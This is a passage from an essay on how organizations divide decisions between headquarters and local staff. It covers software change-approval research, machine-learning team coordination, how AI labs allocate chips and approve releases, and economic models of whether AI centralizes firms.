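They can do this because they can see in the code what others have done. A developer looks at the current code, tries a change and undoes it if it doesn't work. Colfer and Baldwin add that this works best for small changes to code that is easy to understand. Projects usually also have a small core of developers who look after the larger components and talk to each other often.

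Conway's law does not always hold. When volunteers rejected the code of the Mozilla web browser as too complex, a team at the software company Netscape redesigned it. The new version did the same things but was more modular, even though a closely knit team wrote it. Someone had to make this redesign a priority, because nobody working on a single module could have done it alone.

### Approval from outside the team

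To stop teams from breaking each other's work, many companies require a senior manager or a change advisory board outside the team to approve important changes. These approvers do much the same job as the monitors in Punjab. DORA, Google Cloud's research programme on software delivery, surveyed almost 1,000 people about such rules for its *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019). Respondents whose organizations required outside approval were 2.6 times as likely to be among the low performers. The survey found no evidence that formal approval made changes less likely to fail.

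DORA's *Streamlining change approval* warns that people far removed from a change may not understand what it will do, which is a Hayekian argument against central approval. It recommends that a colleague review each change as part of normal work, with automatic tests to catch mistakes. Waiting for approval also leads teams to release more changes at once, which makes failures harder to trace. Suppose a team makes five changes a week. If it releases them weekly and something breaks, the cause could be any of the five changes or a clash between any of 10 pairs. If the team has to wait for a board that meets every four weeks, there are 20 changes and 190 pairs to consider.

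The 2.6 figure is weaker evidence than it looks. DORA's low performers typically released software less than once a month, so a board that meets every two months would put a company in that group almost by definition. The finding about failed changes avoids this problem but not the one that DuPont illustrated. DORA observes that companies often add approvals after a bad release, so failures may have led to the boards. The same respondents also described both the rules and the results, and someone who resents the approval board may judge everything else more harshly.

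Clear rules seemed to help even where changes still needed approval. People who knew exactly how to get a change approved were 1.8 times as likely to be in the best-performing group.

DORA also found that companies with over 5,000 employees delivered software less well than smaller ones, which it attributes mainly to heavy approval processes and tightly coupled code. Loosely coupled code, which lets a team change its part without touching others, was associated with less technical debt, the extra work that past shortcuts create. If DORA is right, a large company can reduce part of its disadvantage by redesigning its software. The survey didn't test this, because it didn't follow companies through such a redesign.

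Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* also associates effective control of changes with automation and less rigid approval. However, both companies sell automation tools, and Google Cloud sells the cloud services that DORA's 2019 report recommends. The agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if it came from researchers without a commercial interest.

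By 2025 DORA was asking mainly about AI. DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 people for the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* and concluded that AI is an "amplifier" that magnifies the strengths of good organizations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones. According to Digital Watch's *AI transforms software development according to DORA 2025 report*, 90 per cent of respondents used AI and over 80 per cent said it made them more productive. The amplifier claim is plausible, because a team that writes code twice as fast gains little if each change still waits a month for a board's approval, and the board now has twice as many changes to read.

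But the survey can't show that AI caused the difference, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that the improvement in 2025 was clear but not huge. DORA had also changed how it measured results since the year before, so the improvement may partly reflect the new method.

### What the centre should decide

The case against approval boards applies to having people far from the work judge individual changes. It is weaker for decisions that affect many teams at once, because a team that decides for itself leaves much of the burden to others.

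Security is one of these. Suppose Team B can save a day by not updating a piece of shared software with a known security hole. An intruder who gets in that way may reach Team A's customer records, so Team A bears most of the risk. Headquarters can set a rule against this without understanding Team B's code, because lists of known holes are general knowledge, the kind Hayek was willing to leave to experts. DORA recommends building such rules into the company's tools, so that checks run automatically and nobody waits for a manual review.

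Shared repositories and common tests also need central support, because each team bears all the inconvenience of following a common system while much of the benefit goes to others. If all the company's code is in one place, for example, Team A can look up who uses its interface before changing it, rather than having to ask around. But a standard can be a bad one. In the 2019 survey, 20 per cent of low performers relied mainly on tools built in-house, compared with 6 per cent of the best performers. DORA had earlier found that teams did better when they could choose their own tools.

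Large migrations show most clearly why local choice can fail. Suppose 20 teams use an old version of a shared library (a collection of ready-made code). Moving to the new version would take each team three days, or 60 in all. Until the last team moves, the library's owners must spend 100 days a year keeping the old version safe. The company would recover those 60 days in about seven months, but a team that moves alone spends three days and saves the owners almost no work, so every team has a reason to wait.

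The right price might persuade teams to leave the old version. Lerner's rule was to charge the cost of one more unit, but one more team on the old version adds almost no upkeep, so the charge would be close to zero and every team would stay. If headquarters split the upkeep equally, each team would owe five days of work a year and would rather spend three days moving. A central deadline would have the same effect with less bookkeeping. Headquarters could also send in specialists, who by their twentieth team will probably convert the code faster than the team could. But a single team may need 60 days because its code depends on an undocumented quirk. It should be able to tell headquarters before the deadline, and headquarters should take that into account.

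### Changing a shared interface

Suppose the software company has grown to 12 teams. Team A runs the customer records, and ten other teams use its interface, which gives one address for each customer. Team A wants to allow several addresses. The change would take Team A 10 days and save it 30 days of workarounds over the next year, after which the company plans to replace the whole system. But the change would break the code of the ten teams that use the interface, and each would need four days to repair it.

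One of Team A's engineers knows that, with five more days of work, the team could instead keep the old request working by having it return the customer's main address. The other teams could then carry on as before.

| Plan | Team A's work | Other teams' work | Days saved | Net gain to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the interface alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change it and let the others repair their code | 10 | 40 | 30 | −20 |
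| Change it but keep the old request working | 15 | 0 | 30 | +15 |

If Team A considers only its own time, it will break the interface, because that leaves it 20 days better off instead of 15. An approval board that knew about the 40 days of repairs would refuse the change. The company would avoid the loss but miss the 15 days it could have gained, because the board wouldn't know about the engineer's idea unless Team A mentioned it.

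Team A should decide, but under a company-wide rule that a team may not break an interface unless it does the repairs itself. Breaking the interface would then take 50 days of Team A's time, so it would keep the old request working without anyone at headquarters having to think of it. Team A should also show the plan to the ten teams first. Someone in Team B may know that one large customer's main address is a warehouse where nobody opens the post. If the two teams can't agree, a manager responsible for both should settle it, since the choice affects both teams and each will favour its own convenience.

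The company should choose its databases differently. Suppose a specialized database would save each team that needed it 20 days a year, but the company would have to spend 60 days a year on backups, security updates and staff who can repair it at night, however many teams used it. Supporting it would be worthwhile for four teams but not for one. No team knows how many others would want it, and moving to another database later could take months. The group that runs the databases should therefore ask all the teams what they need and decide which databases to support, and each team should choose from that list. A team that badly wants a different database could still have it if it does the 60 days of work itself, including the repairs at night.

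## Machine-learning engineering and the organization of AI laboratories

Team A could promise that its old request would keep working because its engineers could test whether the request still returned the right address. Machine learning makes such promises harder to keep. Engineers choose the data and training settings instead of writing the model's rules themselves. A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the data. The same training code run on different data produces a model that behaves differently.

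Suppose Team A has a model that estimates how likely each customer is to leave, and its estimates are twice as high as they should be. Team B uses them in its own model, which offers a discount to anyone with more than a 15 per cent chance of leaving. In training, Team B's model adjusted to the error, so it treats an estimate of 40 per cent as 20. Then Team A corrects its model. A customer with a 20 per cent chance of leaving now gets an estimate of 20, Team B's model treats it as 10, and the customer gets no discount. Both programs run normally, and Team A still sends a percentage.

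Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, drew on their experience at Google to explain why such faults are common. They called the problem "Changing Anything Changes Everything", because a new setting or source of data can alter how a model uses all the others. A model's owners may not know whom to warn about a change, because other teams often use its outputs without telling them. Tools for tracing who uses which data were then much rarer than tools for tracing who uses which code. A company can restrict access to a model's outputs, or keep the old version available until every user has tested the new one, though the old version gradually goes out of date.

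Improving one part of a system can make the whole system worse. Suppose the software company averages two forecasts of server demand, one from Team A and one from Team B. Each is typically off by 10 servers, and their errors are unrelated, so the average is typically off by about 7. Team A then cuts its own error to 9 by switching to the data that Team B uses, but the two forecasts now tend to be wrong in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.8. The average is now typically off by about 9, though Team A can see only that its own forecast has improved.

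### Knowledge that nobody has time to write down

Amershi, Begel and colleagues (2019), in *Software Engineering for Machine Learning*, interviewed 14 people at Microsoft and surveyed 551 more. They found that the format of a dataset could change many times a day, and that datasets rarely came with a description of what each column meant. An engineer working alone could remember which records came from which version, but a large project could not rely on memory. They also concluded that teams whose models affect one another have to work closely together even when their code is separate. Hiding decisions behind an interface, as Parnas recommended, therefore reduces the need for coordination less among machine-learning teams than among other programmers.

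Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, interviewed 18 engineers who ran models for uses such as chatbots, self-driving cars and finance. The researchers had expected this work to be easy to automate, but found that it depended heavily on people checking data and talking to one another. In an earlier report on the interviews, *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), seven engineers described problems with unwritten knowledge. At one company, no one dared to touch parts of a system because the main developer had left. Another engineer said that the team learned faster than it could document, and that people soon lost track of even the notes that were written.

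Knowing which alarms to ignore is an example of tacit knowledge. If a company's system automatically checks 50 columns of data and each has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm on any day, at least one false alarm will occur on about 40 per cent of days. One interviewee estimated that 90 per cent of alerts needed no immediate action. At another company, new engineers panicked on their first shift. The company responded by pairing each of them with an experienced colleague, who could answer their questions and could evidently show what they knew more easily than list it.

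Being close to the work doesn't always mean knowing what is happening. Hayek's man on the spot could see that a machine was idle, but problems with a machine-learning model can be harder to see. One engineer in finance waited at least two weeks to find out whether a model's predictions had been right. Another accidentally swapped the correct answers in the training data, and a colleague happened to notice while reading the code. If nobody had noticed, the model would have become slightly less accurate and the team would probably never have known why.

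Some of these troubles came from too much local freedom. At one company, every engineer working on a model had a private copy of the program that tested it, each with a few changes, so they disagreed about whether a new version was better. The company then introduced a common test. Another company made engineers queue to have their changes tested, which slowed them down, but the engineer who described it thought the delay was worthwhile. A common test lets a company compare ideas from people who have reason to favour their own, and headquarters can require one without knowing which idea is best. The engineers still have to keep adding to the test, because they are the ones who see new kinds of failure.

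These interviews took place before AI wrote much of the code. AI agents can now write and repair the programs that move data, which Sculley and colleagues estimated could make up 95 per cent of a mature system. Code written by AI can also fail without an error message. In *Durable Objects are Made for Agents*, Calvin French-Owen (2026) described agents' code that sometimes made users wait tens of seconds because it broke one platform's unusual rules about what may run at the same time. That is one programmer's experience with ordinary software, but in machine learning, an agent that didn't know about last month's format change could presumably make the same kind of mistake and leave even less trace.

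### Small experiments

Engineers often can't explain why a successful idea worked, let alone predict that it would. One interviewee said that people try everything and then "backfit some nice-sounding explanation". The most productive colleague this engineer knew was the one who ran the most experiments. Another engineer disagreed and thought companies wasted effort by running experiments just to keep their chips busy. One machine-learning team spent a long time improving its models without improving the product, until someone on a different team changed one setting and the system worked much better.

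If engineers invent their explanations afterwards, a head office that requires a written case before each experiment will mostly learn who writes well. Whether it should review them anyway depends on how much the experiments cost. Suppose researchers have 20 ideas, one worth $100,000 and the rest worth nothing. A reviewer would reject half of the bad ideas but have a 30 per cent chance of rejecting the good one.

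| Cost of each experiment | Expected gain without review | Expected gain with review |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $90,000 | $64,900 |
| $2,000 | $60,000 | $49,600 |
| $4,500 | $10,000 | $24,100 |

The review pays for itself only when an experiment costs more than about $3,100, even if the reviewer works instantly and for free. Below that, it is cheaper to run the bad experiments than to risk losing the good one. The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, so a laboratory could sensibly let researchers run small experiments without approval but require it for large ones.

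The 2022 report concluded that engineers' time, not computing capacity, limited how many experiments a company could run. This has probably changed. If an AI agent can write the code for an experiment in a few minutes, researchers will want to run many more experiments and will compete harder for chips. Someone will also have to keep track of the results, which several interviewees already found difficult.

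### One run, many decisions

One response to entangled models is to combine them into fewer, larger ones, which an interviewee described as a general trend. This removes dependencies between models but makes more people depend on the same one. AI laboratories have taken this furthest. A frontier training run, meant to produce one of the most capable models, occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and many product teams then build on the result. The laboratory can't divide the decision about how to use those chips among teams, as it can with small experiments, because twenty teams with a twentieth of the chips each could train only small models.

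Small experiments don't fully settle how to set up a large run. Sculley and colleagues warned that results at small scale rarely match those at full scale. Google tested some choices for its PaLM model on a version about a ninth of the size, but according to the HITY Workshop's *HITY Protocol*, those tests didn't show how to set the full model's learning rate, which determines how much each training step changes the weights. PaLM's full run took about two months, so correcting a mistake was expensive. Somebody has to approve such a run without knowing whether its design will work.

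Once a training run has started, the people watching it hold the useful knowledge. In 2022 Meta released a language model called OPT-175B, and Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* announced that the company was also publishing the run's logbook. *OPT-175B*, a short web page about the model, describes 114 pages of entries recording the on-call engineers' work between 5 November 2021 and 6 January 2022.

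Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) reported in *OPT* that the training loss, which measures the model's errors, sometimes shot up instead of falling. When this happened, the engineers went back to a saved copy of the model, lowered the learning rate and restarted. In one stretch they cut the maximum learning rate three times, raised it, and then cut it twice more. They also tried a simpler training method, but switched back when progress stalled.

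After several failures, the team noticed that the loss tended to shoot up when two other readings went wrong: the scaling factor that keeps very small numbers from being rounded to zero, and the size of the signals in the model's last layer. It then began restarting from points where the scaling factor was still healthy and after which the signals would shrink. Nobody could have put this rule in the plan for the run, because the team discovered it by restarting.

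Broken hardware caused at least 35 manual restarts and, by the team's estimate, more than 70 automatic ones. That is about one restart every 14 hours, so a weekly report to headquarters would have been a dozen restarts out of date. Each day spent waiting for headquarters to answer would have wasted nearly 24,000 chip-hours. *OPT-175B* estimates that the job was running only 52 to 59 per cent of the time. The true figure may be higher, because the estimate assumes that the chips always ran at top speed.

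The decisions in a frontier training run therefore belong at different levels of the laboratory. Headquarters has to decide whether to train the model, how large to make it and how many chips to commit, because other teams lose those chips. The engineers on call have to decide whether to restart tonight and from which saved copy. If they think the design itself is failing, the decision should return to headquarters, which will depend heavily on the engineers' judgment of the readings.

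The OPT logbook records one run by a company that chose to publish it. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of Spanish-led language models, notes that developers have rarely released complete logbooks. Other teams may have had fewer problems or more.

### Turning night shifts into software

Computers now routinely do much of what the OPT engineers did by hand. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes a group that restarted its early runs by hand and lost a good deal of progress each time. A month later, the group had improved its software to save the model more often and stop training cleanly, and a run of a larger model lost much less progress.

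Large runs need this because every chip depends on the others. *LLM360 K2* (2025) explains that when one of the project's 480 chips failed, the whole job had to restart. The team kept four spare machines beside the 60 in use and swapped one in whenever a machine broke, which happened almost every week. Larger runs stop more often. If each machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, a run on 60 machines will stop on about 6 per cent of days, and a run on 2,000 machines on about 86 per cent.

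According to a talk by sam.onl (2026), the training run for Meta's later model Llama 3 405B used about 16,000 chips and failed 419 times in 54 days, but software handled 99 per cent of the recoveries. People handled only about four, compared with at least 35 in the OPT run, which used a sixteenth as many chips. Codification worked well here because a broken chip looks much the same each time, so engineers who have replaced a hundred can write a program that replaces the next one.

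The Salamandra team, however, queued a new job by hand each time an error interrupted its run, though it noted that its scheduling software could easily take over some of this work. Responding to a sudden rise in the loss is harder to automate than responding to a broken chip, because the cause may lie in the data, the settings or a design that no earlier run has used. A laboratory that tries something new will therefore need people who can interpret unfamiliar readings, at least until they or their AI agents have worked out a new rule, while one that copies last year's model can rely mostly on last year's software.

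### Researchers as executives

French-Owen worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025 and helped launch Codex, its coding agent. In *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025), published three weeks after he left, he writes that most ideas at the company came from below, especially in research. When he arrived and asked about the plan for the next quarter, someone told him there wasn't one, though the company later made one. The head of Codex told him to think of each researcher as a "mini-executive". Small groups started projects without asking permission, and others joined if the work looked promising.

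French-Owen says three or four prototypes of Codex existed before the company decided to launch one. Building several can be a reasonable way to search when nobody knows which approach will work. If each prototype has a 40 per cent chance of success, and their chances are independent, four give an 87 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. The freedom that produced these prototypes also produced the half a dozen or so libraries French-Owen saw for tasks such as managing queues. Programmers have known how to manage queues for decades, so extra versions add little except maintenance.

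OpenAI's central leadership did more than this description suggests. The company had set a goal in November 2024 to launch a coding agent the following year, so the Codex teams did not choose their aims entirely on their own. When they needed experienced engineers from ChatGPT, they asked ChatGPT's managers and had two the next day. French-Owen adds that senior leaders were closely involved in daily Slack discussions and that the company committed fully once it had chosen a direction. His colleagues resembled employees under the kind of boss Simon later described, who names a result and leaves the method open.

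French-Owen thought good research managers were rare and extremely valuable because they could see how separate projects might fit together in one large training run. Promising small experiments then went into that run. Foss and Foss attributed this kind of knowledge to Todd, who knew how his employees' jobs depended on one another but not how to do them. Such a manager must still judge which experiments to trust, and a researcher whose method failed in the last large run may reasonably blame another team's data.

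Local choice also left some work undone. According to French-Owen, researchers worked on problems that intrigued them and probably wouldn't pay attention to one that seemed boring or already solved. If others depend on such work, somebody with authority has to assign it or reward researchers for doing it. This is often true of tests and shared tools. He recalls that the company's shared tests often broke and could take half an hour to run, although teams were working hard to improve them.

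All this comes from one person, who admired the company and spent his last months there on one product. He calls it his "little window" into an organization that grew from about 1,000 to over 3,000 people while he worked there. People who worked on safety, or whose projects lost out, might describe the same freedom differently, as Valve's former employees did.

### Dividing the chips

French-Owen says that nearly every other expense at OpenAI was negligible compared with the cost of chips, but he doesn't explain how the company allocated them. Whether managers or researchers should make this decision is probably the hardest such question for a laboratory, because researchers know the most about their own projects but can't all have the chips they want.

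Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 chips and 20 research teams, and a frontier run needs 8,000. If headquarters gives each team 500 chips, the run will need as many chips as 16 teams hold. Every team will be able to use the finished model whether or not it contributed, so each would rather the others gave up their chips. An internal market like Google's auction would not solve this by itself, since no single team gains enough from the run to outbid the rest. Headquarters has to set aside the 8,000 chips before dividing the other 2,000 among the teams.

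The laboratory then has 2,000 chips for the 20 teams. If it asks the teams how many they need, they will exaggerate, as in Dessein's model. An auction would discourage exaggeration, but the winners would depend on the budgets headquarters had already given out. The laboratory could instead give every team 40 chips without requiring a justification, and lend the remaining 1,200 to the three projects with the best results on a common test. The teams would decide what to try, and headquarters could rely on test results, which are better evidence than the teams' promises.

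This scheme works badly for an idea that shows its value only at a large scale, because the idea would fail the small test every time. The researchers who propose it might object that the test was unfair, and headquarters has no cheap way to tell whether they are right. It could keep a few hundred chips for exceptions, but whoever awards them will need to be able to judge researchers, an ability Knight thought was central to business.

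Competition for chips can also be a reason to combine whole laboratories. In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind. Two laboratories that each train a frontier model need roughly twice the chips, and neither has much reason to stop its own training run to free chips for the other. A single head can commit all the chips to one run. But the company then has one attempt where it might have had two, and if the people who chose the design are mistaken, no rival team in the company will show them. The larger the run, the harder it is for a company to follow OpenAI's approach of building several prototypes and picking the best.

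### Who can release a model, and who can stop it

Leading laboratories have published safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they will test for and give senior leaders or a company-wide committee the final decision on releasing a model. The argument for this resembles the one for central security rules. The team that built the model gets most of the credit for launching it, but a mistake would harm the rest of the company and people outside it. People at headquarters may also know of legal duties or other risks that the team has never had to consider. An interviewee in the 2022 report said that 40 to 50 per cent of ideas reached an initial launch, and that the company then dropped about half of those for legal, privacy or other reasons.

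But the first sign of trouble often appears to someone well below the committee. One interviewee had worked on a customer-service chatbot that the company released very slowly, starting with a small percentage of users. When a product colleague noticed an odd reply, they messaged the engineers to ask whether a rule should block it. The engineers added many such rules, including one that stopped the chatbot from guessing when a business opened. The warning went directly to someone who could act on it. However, the engineer telling the story was proud of the launch, and a wrong opening time is a mild failure, so the example doesn't show how often warnings reach the right person.

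A report to a committee can omit a warning that the full test results contain. Suppose testers give a model 10,000 tasks, of which 40 concern one dangerous subject, and it behaves badly in ten of those 40 and nowhere else. The summary will show that it behaved well 99.9 per cent of the time, although it failed a quarter of the tests that mattered most. Hayek expected statistics to lose this kind of detail. Headquarters can ask for separate results on a dangerous subject only if somebody has thought of that subject. The interviewees often discovered only after release which groups of cases their models handled badly.

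Foss and Foss treated the right to delegate a decision and the right to veto it as parts of the same authority. For safety, a laboratory could separate them, letting several people stop a release but only the leadership approve one. Suppose a week's delay costs $1 million and releasing a dangerous model would cost $200 million. A tester who thinks the model has more than a 1 in 200 chance of being dangerous should be able to stop the release for a week, provided a week is long enough to find out. The tester need not prove the danger beforehand, or even be able to explain exactly what looked wrong.

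Dessein's warning about vetoes matters less here, because a team that tones down a risky model to get past the testers is doing what the laboratory wants. A team that learns to hide the risk is more dangerous, so the testers should choose their own tests and report to someone other than the head of the product. French-Owen found that more people at OpenAI worked on safety than outsiders supposed, mainly on practical risks such as abuse and biological weapons, but that most of their work went unpublished. Outsiders therefore have little chance to check whether safety warnings reach the people who decide.

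Testers can also stop too many releases. At a 1 in 200 chance of real danger, nearly all their alarms will be false even if their judgment is excellent, and people tend to ignore such alarms, as the engineers who ignored most of their alerts did. Leaders who want to keep hearing about the rare real danger will have to accept losing a week to a false alarm as normal and not hold it against the tester who raised it.

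## Whether AI lets headquarters know what local staff know

Software could take over most restarts of large training runs because engineers had turned what they learned on night shifts into rules. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, 2025) consider what would happen to firms if AI could do the same with most of what people know at work. They mean "transformative" AI, which could do all the thinking that people do.

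Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such AI to move decisions toward headquarters for two reasons. It could turn local knowledge into records and model weights, which headquarters can own and copy. It could also let headquarters take in far more information before each decision. Hayek's man on the spot would then lose much of his advantage. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

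### Who should own the café

Their argument starts with ownership. They use a theory by the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore about effort that no contract can specify, such as a café manager's effort to learn what the neighbourhood likes to eat. People put in the effort first and bargain over the proceeds later. A manager who owns her café can keep running it if the bargaining fails, so she can hold out for a larger share, which gives her a reason to learn.

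Suppose two café managers can each work with headquarters but not with each other. The coordination gain, λ, is the factor by which a person's effort rises in value when headquarters directs both cafés together. Local autonomy, α, is the value of a manager's effort when she works alone, as a share of its value when she works with headquarters.

Suppose one manager's extra effort is worth $100 when she and headquarters run her café together. If α is 0.2, it is worth $20 when she runs the café alone. The theory calculates each share by assuming that the three people join the business in random order and that each receives the average amount they add by joining. The manager joins before headquarters half the time, so she gets half of what her effort is worth alone. She also gets a sixth of what it is worth with headquarters only, and a third of what it is worth when all three cooperate. This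 last amount is the same whoever owns the cafés, so it does not affect the comparison.

If she owns her café, she gets half of $20 and a sixth of $100, or $26.67. If headquarters owns both cafés, she can earn nothing alone. But headquarters can now coordinate the two cafés, so she gets a sixth of $100 × λ, which is more than $26.67 if λ is above 1.6. In general, central ownership is better whenever

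λ > 1 + 3α.

It can also be better when λ is lower, because headquarters always has more reason to invest in cafés that it owns.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's problem by assuming that a café is worthless without its manager's local knowledge and that she cannot hand this knowledge over. If headquarters owns both cafés but has only one manager, the other café is useless and there is nothing to coordinate. The manager's reward therefore falls to a sixth of $100, however large λ is. Headquarters gains nothing in return, since it can't run a café without the manager's knowledge, so each manager should own her café.

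| Who owns the cafés | Who owns the local knowledge | Manager's reward for effort worth $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Managers | $26.67 |
| Headquarters | Managers | $16.67 |
| Headquarters | Headquarters, with λ = 1.3 | $21.67 |
| Headquarters | Headquarters, with λ = 2 | $33.33 |

If AI can codify what the managers know, headquarters can own the knowledge along with the cafés, and the first condition applies again.

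In the last row, the manager has more reason to learn than before, even though she has lost both her café and her knowledge, because the model assumes her effort is worth something only while she stays. But if headquarters can record what she learns and keep using it after dismissing her, she has little to bargain with. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn in their conclusion that centralization may weaken people's reasons to invest in their own skills, but their condition for central ownership doesn't account for this effect.

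### Ten cafés and limited attention

Headquarters may own everything it needs to know and still lack the time to use it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore extend the model to N similar units, of which headquarters can process only K. Central ownership is certain to be better if

λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)].

For ten cafés with a local autonomy of 0.2, the required gain depends heavily on K.

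| Cafés headquarters can process | Coordination gain needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6.22 |
| 5 | 2.49 |
| 10 | 1.24 |

AI raises K. By 2025 some models could process a couple of thousand pages at once, and search tools could find relevant facts in much larger records. If this let headquarters process information from ten cafés instead of five, the gain needed would halve.

The effect is so strong partly because the model compares only owning every café with owning none. A café that headquarters owns but has no time for gets none of the gain from working together. But a headquarters that can handle five cafés is unlikely to buy ten and neglect half of them. If it bought only five and left the rest to their managers, the same arithmetic would require a gain of only about 1.24 for those five. Limited attention is therefore a good reason to leave some cafés to their managers, but a weaker reason than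 the table suggests to leave them all.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not estimate λ or α for any real company. Their model shows the direction of AI's effect if AI made knowledge transferable, but not whether a given firm has crossed the threshold.

### Cookies and superstores

Their most detailed example is Mrs. Fields' Cookies, which Jensen and Meckling had also used. In the 1980s the company's computers told each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to emphasize, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," its co-founder Debbi Fields said in 1987. That year the company bought a chain of 119 bakeries. According to *Mrs. Fields' Original Cookies, Inc*, a company history, the software helped the company cut the chain's administrative staff from 53 to three in four weeks.

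Mrs. Fields is a complicated example because it lost $19 million in 1988 and closed 85 of its 500 shops, and in 1993 its lenders took over nearly 80 per cent of it. The Los Angeles Times' *Creditors Put Bite on Mrs. Fields Cookies* (1993) blamed debt from rapid expansion and a recession that had hit shopping malls hard. Neither cause shows that the software gave bad advice, but the company history also blames Debbi Fields's insistence on managing everything personally and her reluctance to franchise.

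The magazine SUCCESS (1993) reported that by September 1993 the company was replacing employed managers with franchisees in 250 shops. The company kept the software, which still forecast how much each shop should bake in the next hour. One franchisee, who had doubled his shop's sales, sent sample trays to nearby businesses, and a bank ordered $1,000 worth of cookies. The software worked from past sales, so it presumably could not have suggested the bank as a customer. SUCCESS was recommending franchising to its readers and did not compare these shops with similar ones that the company still ran, so the doubled sales are weak evidence that franchising raised sales.

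Still, Mrs. Fields ended up with central forecasts and locally owned stores, a combination that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model leaves out. In the model, each piece of knowledge has one owner, who can keep others from using it. But a forecast is easy to copy, so headquarters and the franchisee can both have it.

Walmart fits the prediction better. From 1987 it linked its stores by satellite to its head office in Bentonville, Arkansas, where managers could then see sales of each item as they happened. By 1991 its system automatically produced restocking orders for each store. Managers at the head office decided what each store would stock and how much. Staff there could now learn from till data what a local shopkeeper might once have known best, such as which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream.

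Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite the growth of large companies. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. Across the private sector, the four largest firms' share of an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that spend more on information technology have grown larger, mainly in sales rather than staff.

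These figures show which companies sell the most, but not who makes decisions inside them. A giant retailer could leave its store managers as free as independent shopkeepers. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues measured managers' autonomy directly and found that plant managers with planning software made more of their own decisions. Headquarters may also have local data and not use it, as happened at the retail chains that charged one price everywhere.

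Most of this evidence is also about older technology. Walmart and Mrs. Fields centralized their decisions with ordinary databases and forecasts, decades before language models existed. In one of the few recent examples in the chapter, Anthropic let a language model run a small shop, which failed to make a profit.

### When headquarters' knowledge moves out

The economist Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are wrong about who holds the tacit knowledge. In a franchise, headquarters often has the know-how that is hardest to copy, about marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already sets out many of the local manager's tasks. If AI can transfer tacit knowledge, it could give the owner of one restaurant the demand forecasts and stock planning that only a chain could once afford, and she might no longer need the chain.

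In the café model, giving managers what headquarters knows would raise local autonomy (α), because a manager could do more alone. If α rose from 0.2 to 0.6, the coordination gain needed to guarantee central ownership would rise from 1.6 to 2.8. AI would therefore make central ownership less attractive, even though it would also make it possible by codifying what managers know.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that headquarters' knowledge can reach local units, but argue that the centre still has the advantage when units depend strongly on each other. This is reasonable for the software company's two teams, since even an excellent forecast would not give Team A the servers Team B is using, but it is less convincing for cafés in different towns.

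Goldfarb adds that coordination doesn't always require central decisions. Online platforms such as Shopify handle payments and logistics for many small sellers, who still decide what to sell. The sellers get some of the benefits of coordination without giving up ownership. But the platform's owner sets the terms, and a seller with no good alternative has to accept them.

He also expects AI to spread quickly, as personal computers and mobile phones did. By late 2024, 40 per cent of American adults under 65 were using generative AI. If everyone can buy the same models, a large company has no special advantage in processing information. It may still have better data, because a chain has sales data from a thousand shops rather than an independent owner's one.

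Some of the disagreement comes from confusing centralization within firms with centralization across the economy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has predicted that one person with AI will be able to run a billion-dollar company. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite this as an example of centralization, while Goldfarb thinks it could equally be radical decentralization. Decisions within such a company would be completely centralized, but an economy of many such companies would be much less centralized than an economy of a few large corporations.

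### What to leave out

A company that wants its AI to know what its staff know has to decide what information to give it. In *Context Engineering*, the blogger cpwalker, who builds AI systems for legal work, objects that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat codifying knowledge as all or nothing. In their model, knowledge is either stuck in a manager's head or fully usable by headquarters. Nothing is lost when it is codified, and nobody has to pay to keep it up to date.

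For example, suppose a start-up spent three years accepting risky contract terms because it needed customers, and all those contracts are on file. An AI that learns from the full file will treat the risky terms as the company's normal standard and propose them again. A lawyer who was there when the company stopped accepting those terms knows which contracts to leave out, but that information isn't in the contracts. Recording more doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse.

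Even a company with good records has to choose which ones to give an AI for each task, because reviewing a purchase requires different documents from reviewing a sale. The company also has to update these choices as its aims and markets change. cpwalker calls this work context engineering, a term from an Anthropic guide, and argues that its cost reduces the gains from centralization and won't fall to zero as models improve.

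Suppose we change the café example so that perfect codification would give a coordination gain of 1.8, above the 1.6 that guarantees central ownership is better. If poor selection and outdated records waste 30 per cent of the extra 0.8, the gain falls to 1.56. Central ownership might still be better, but it is no longer guaranteed to be.

In another example from the essay, the author built a system to analyse hundreds of sales conversations and found that customers in one group kept describing the same unmet need. No salesperson could have noticed this from their own calls, which suggests how much headquarters can gain. The author had to know the company well to set up the analysis, but the company then used the result to change its priorities and sales strategy. In both examples, local experts are still necessary but don't necessarily make the decision, so context engineering is a better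 argument for keeping them than for leaving decisions with them. The lawyer might spend her days choosing which contracts the AI reads while headquarters sets the terms.

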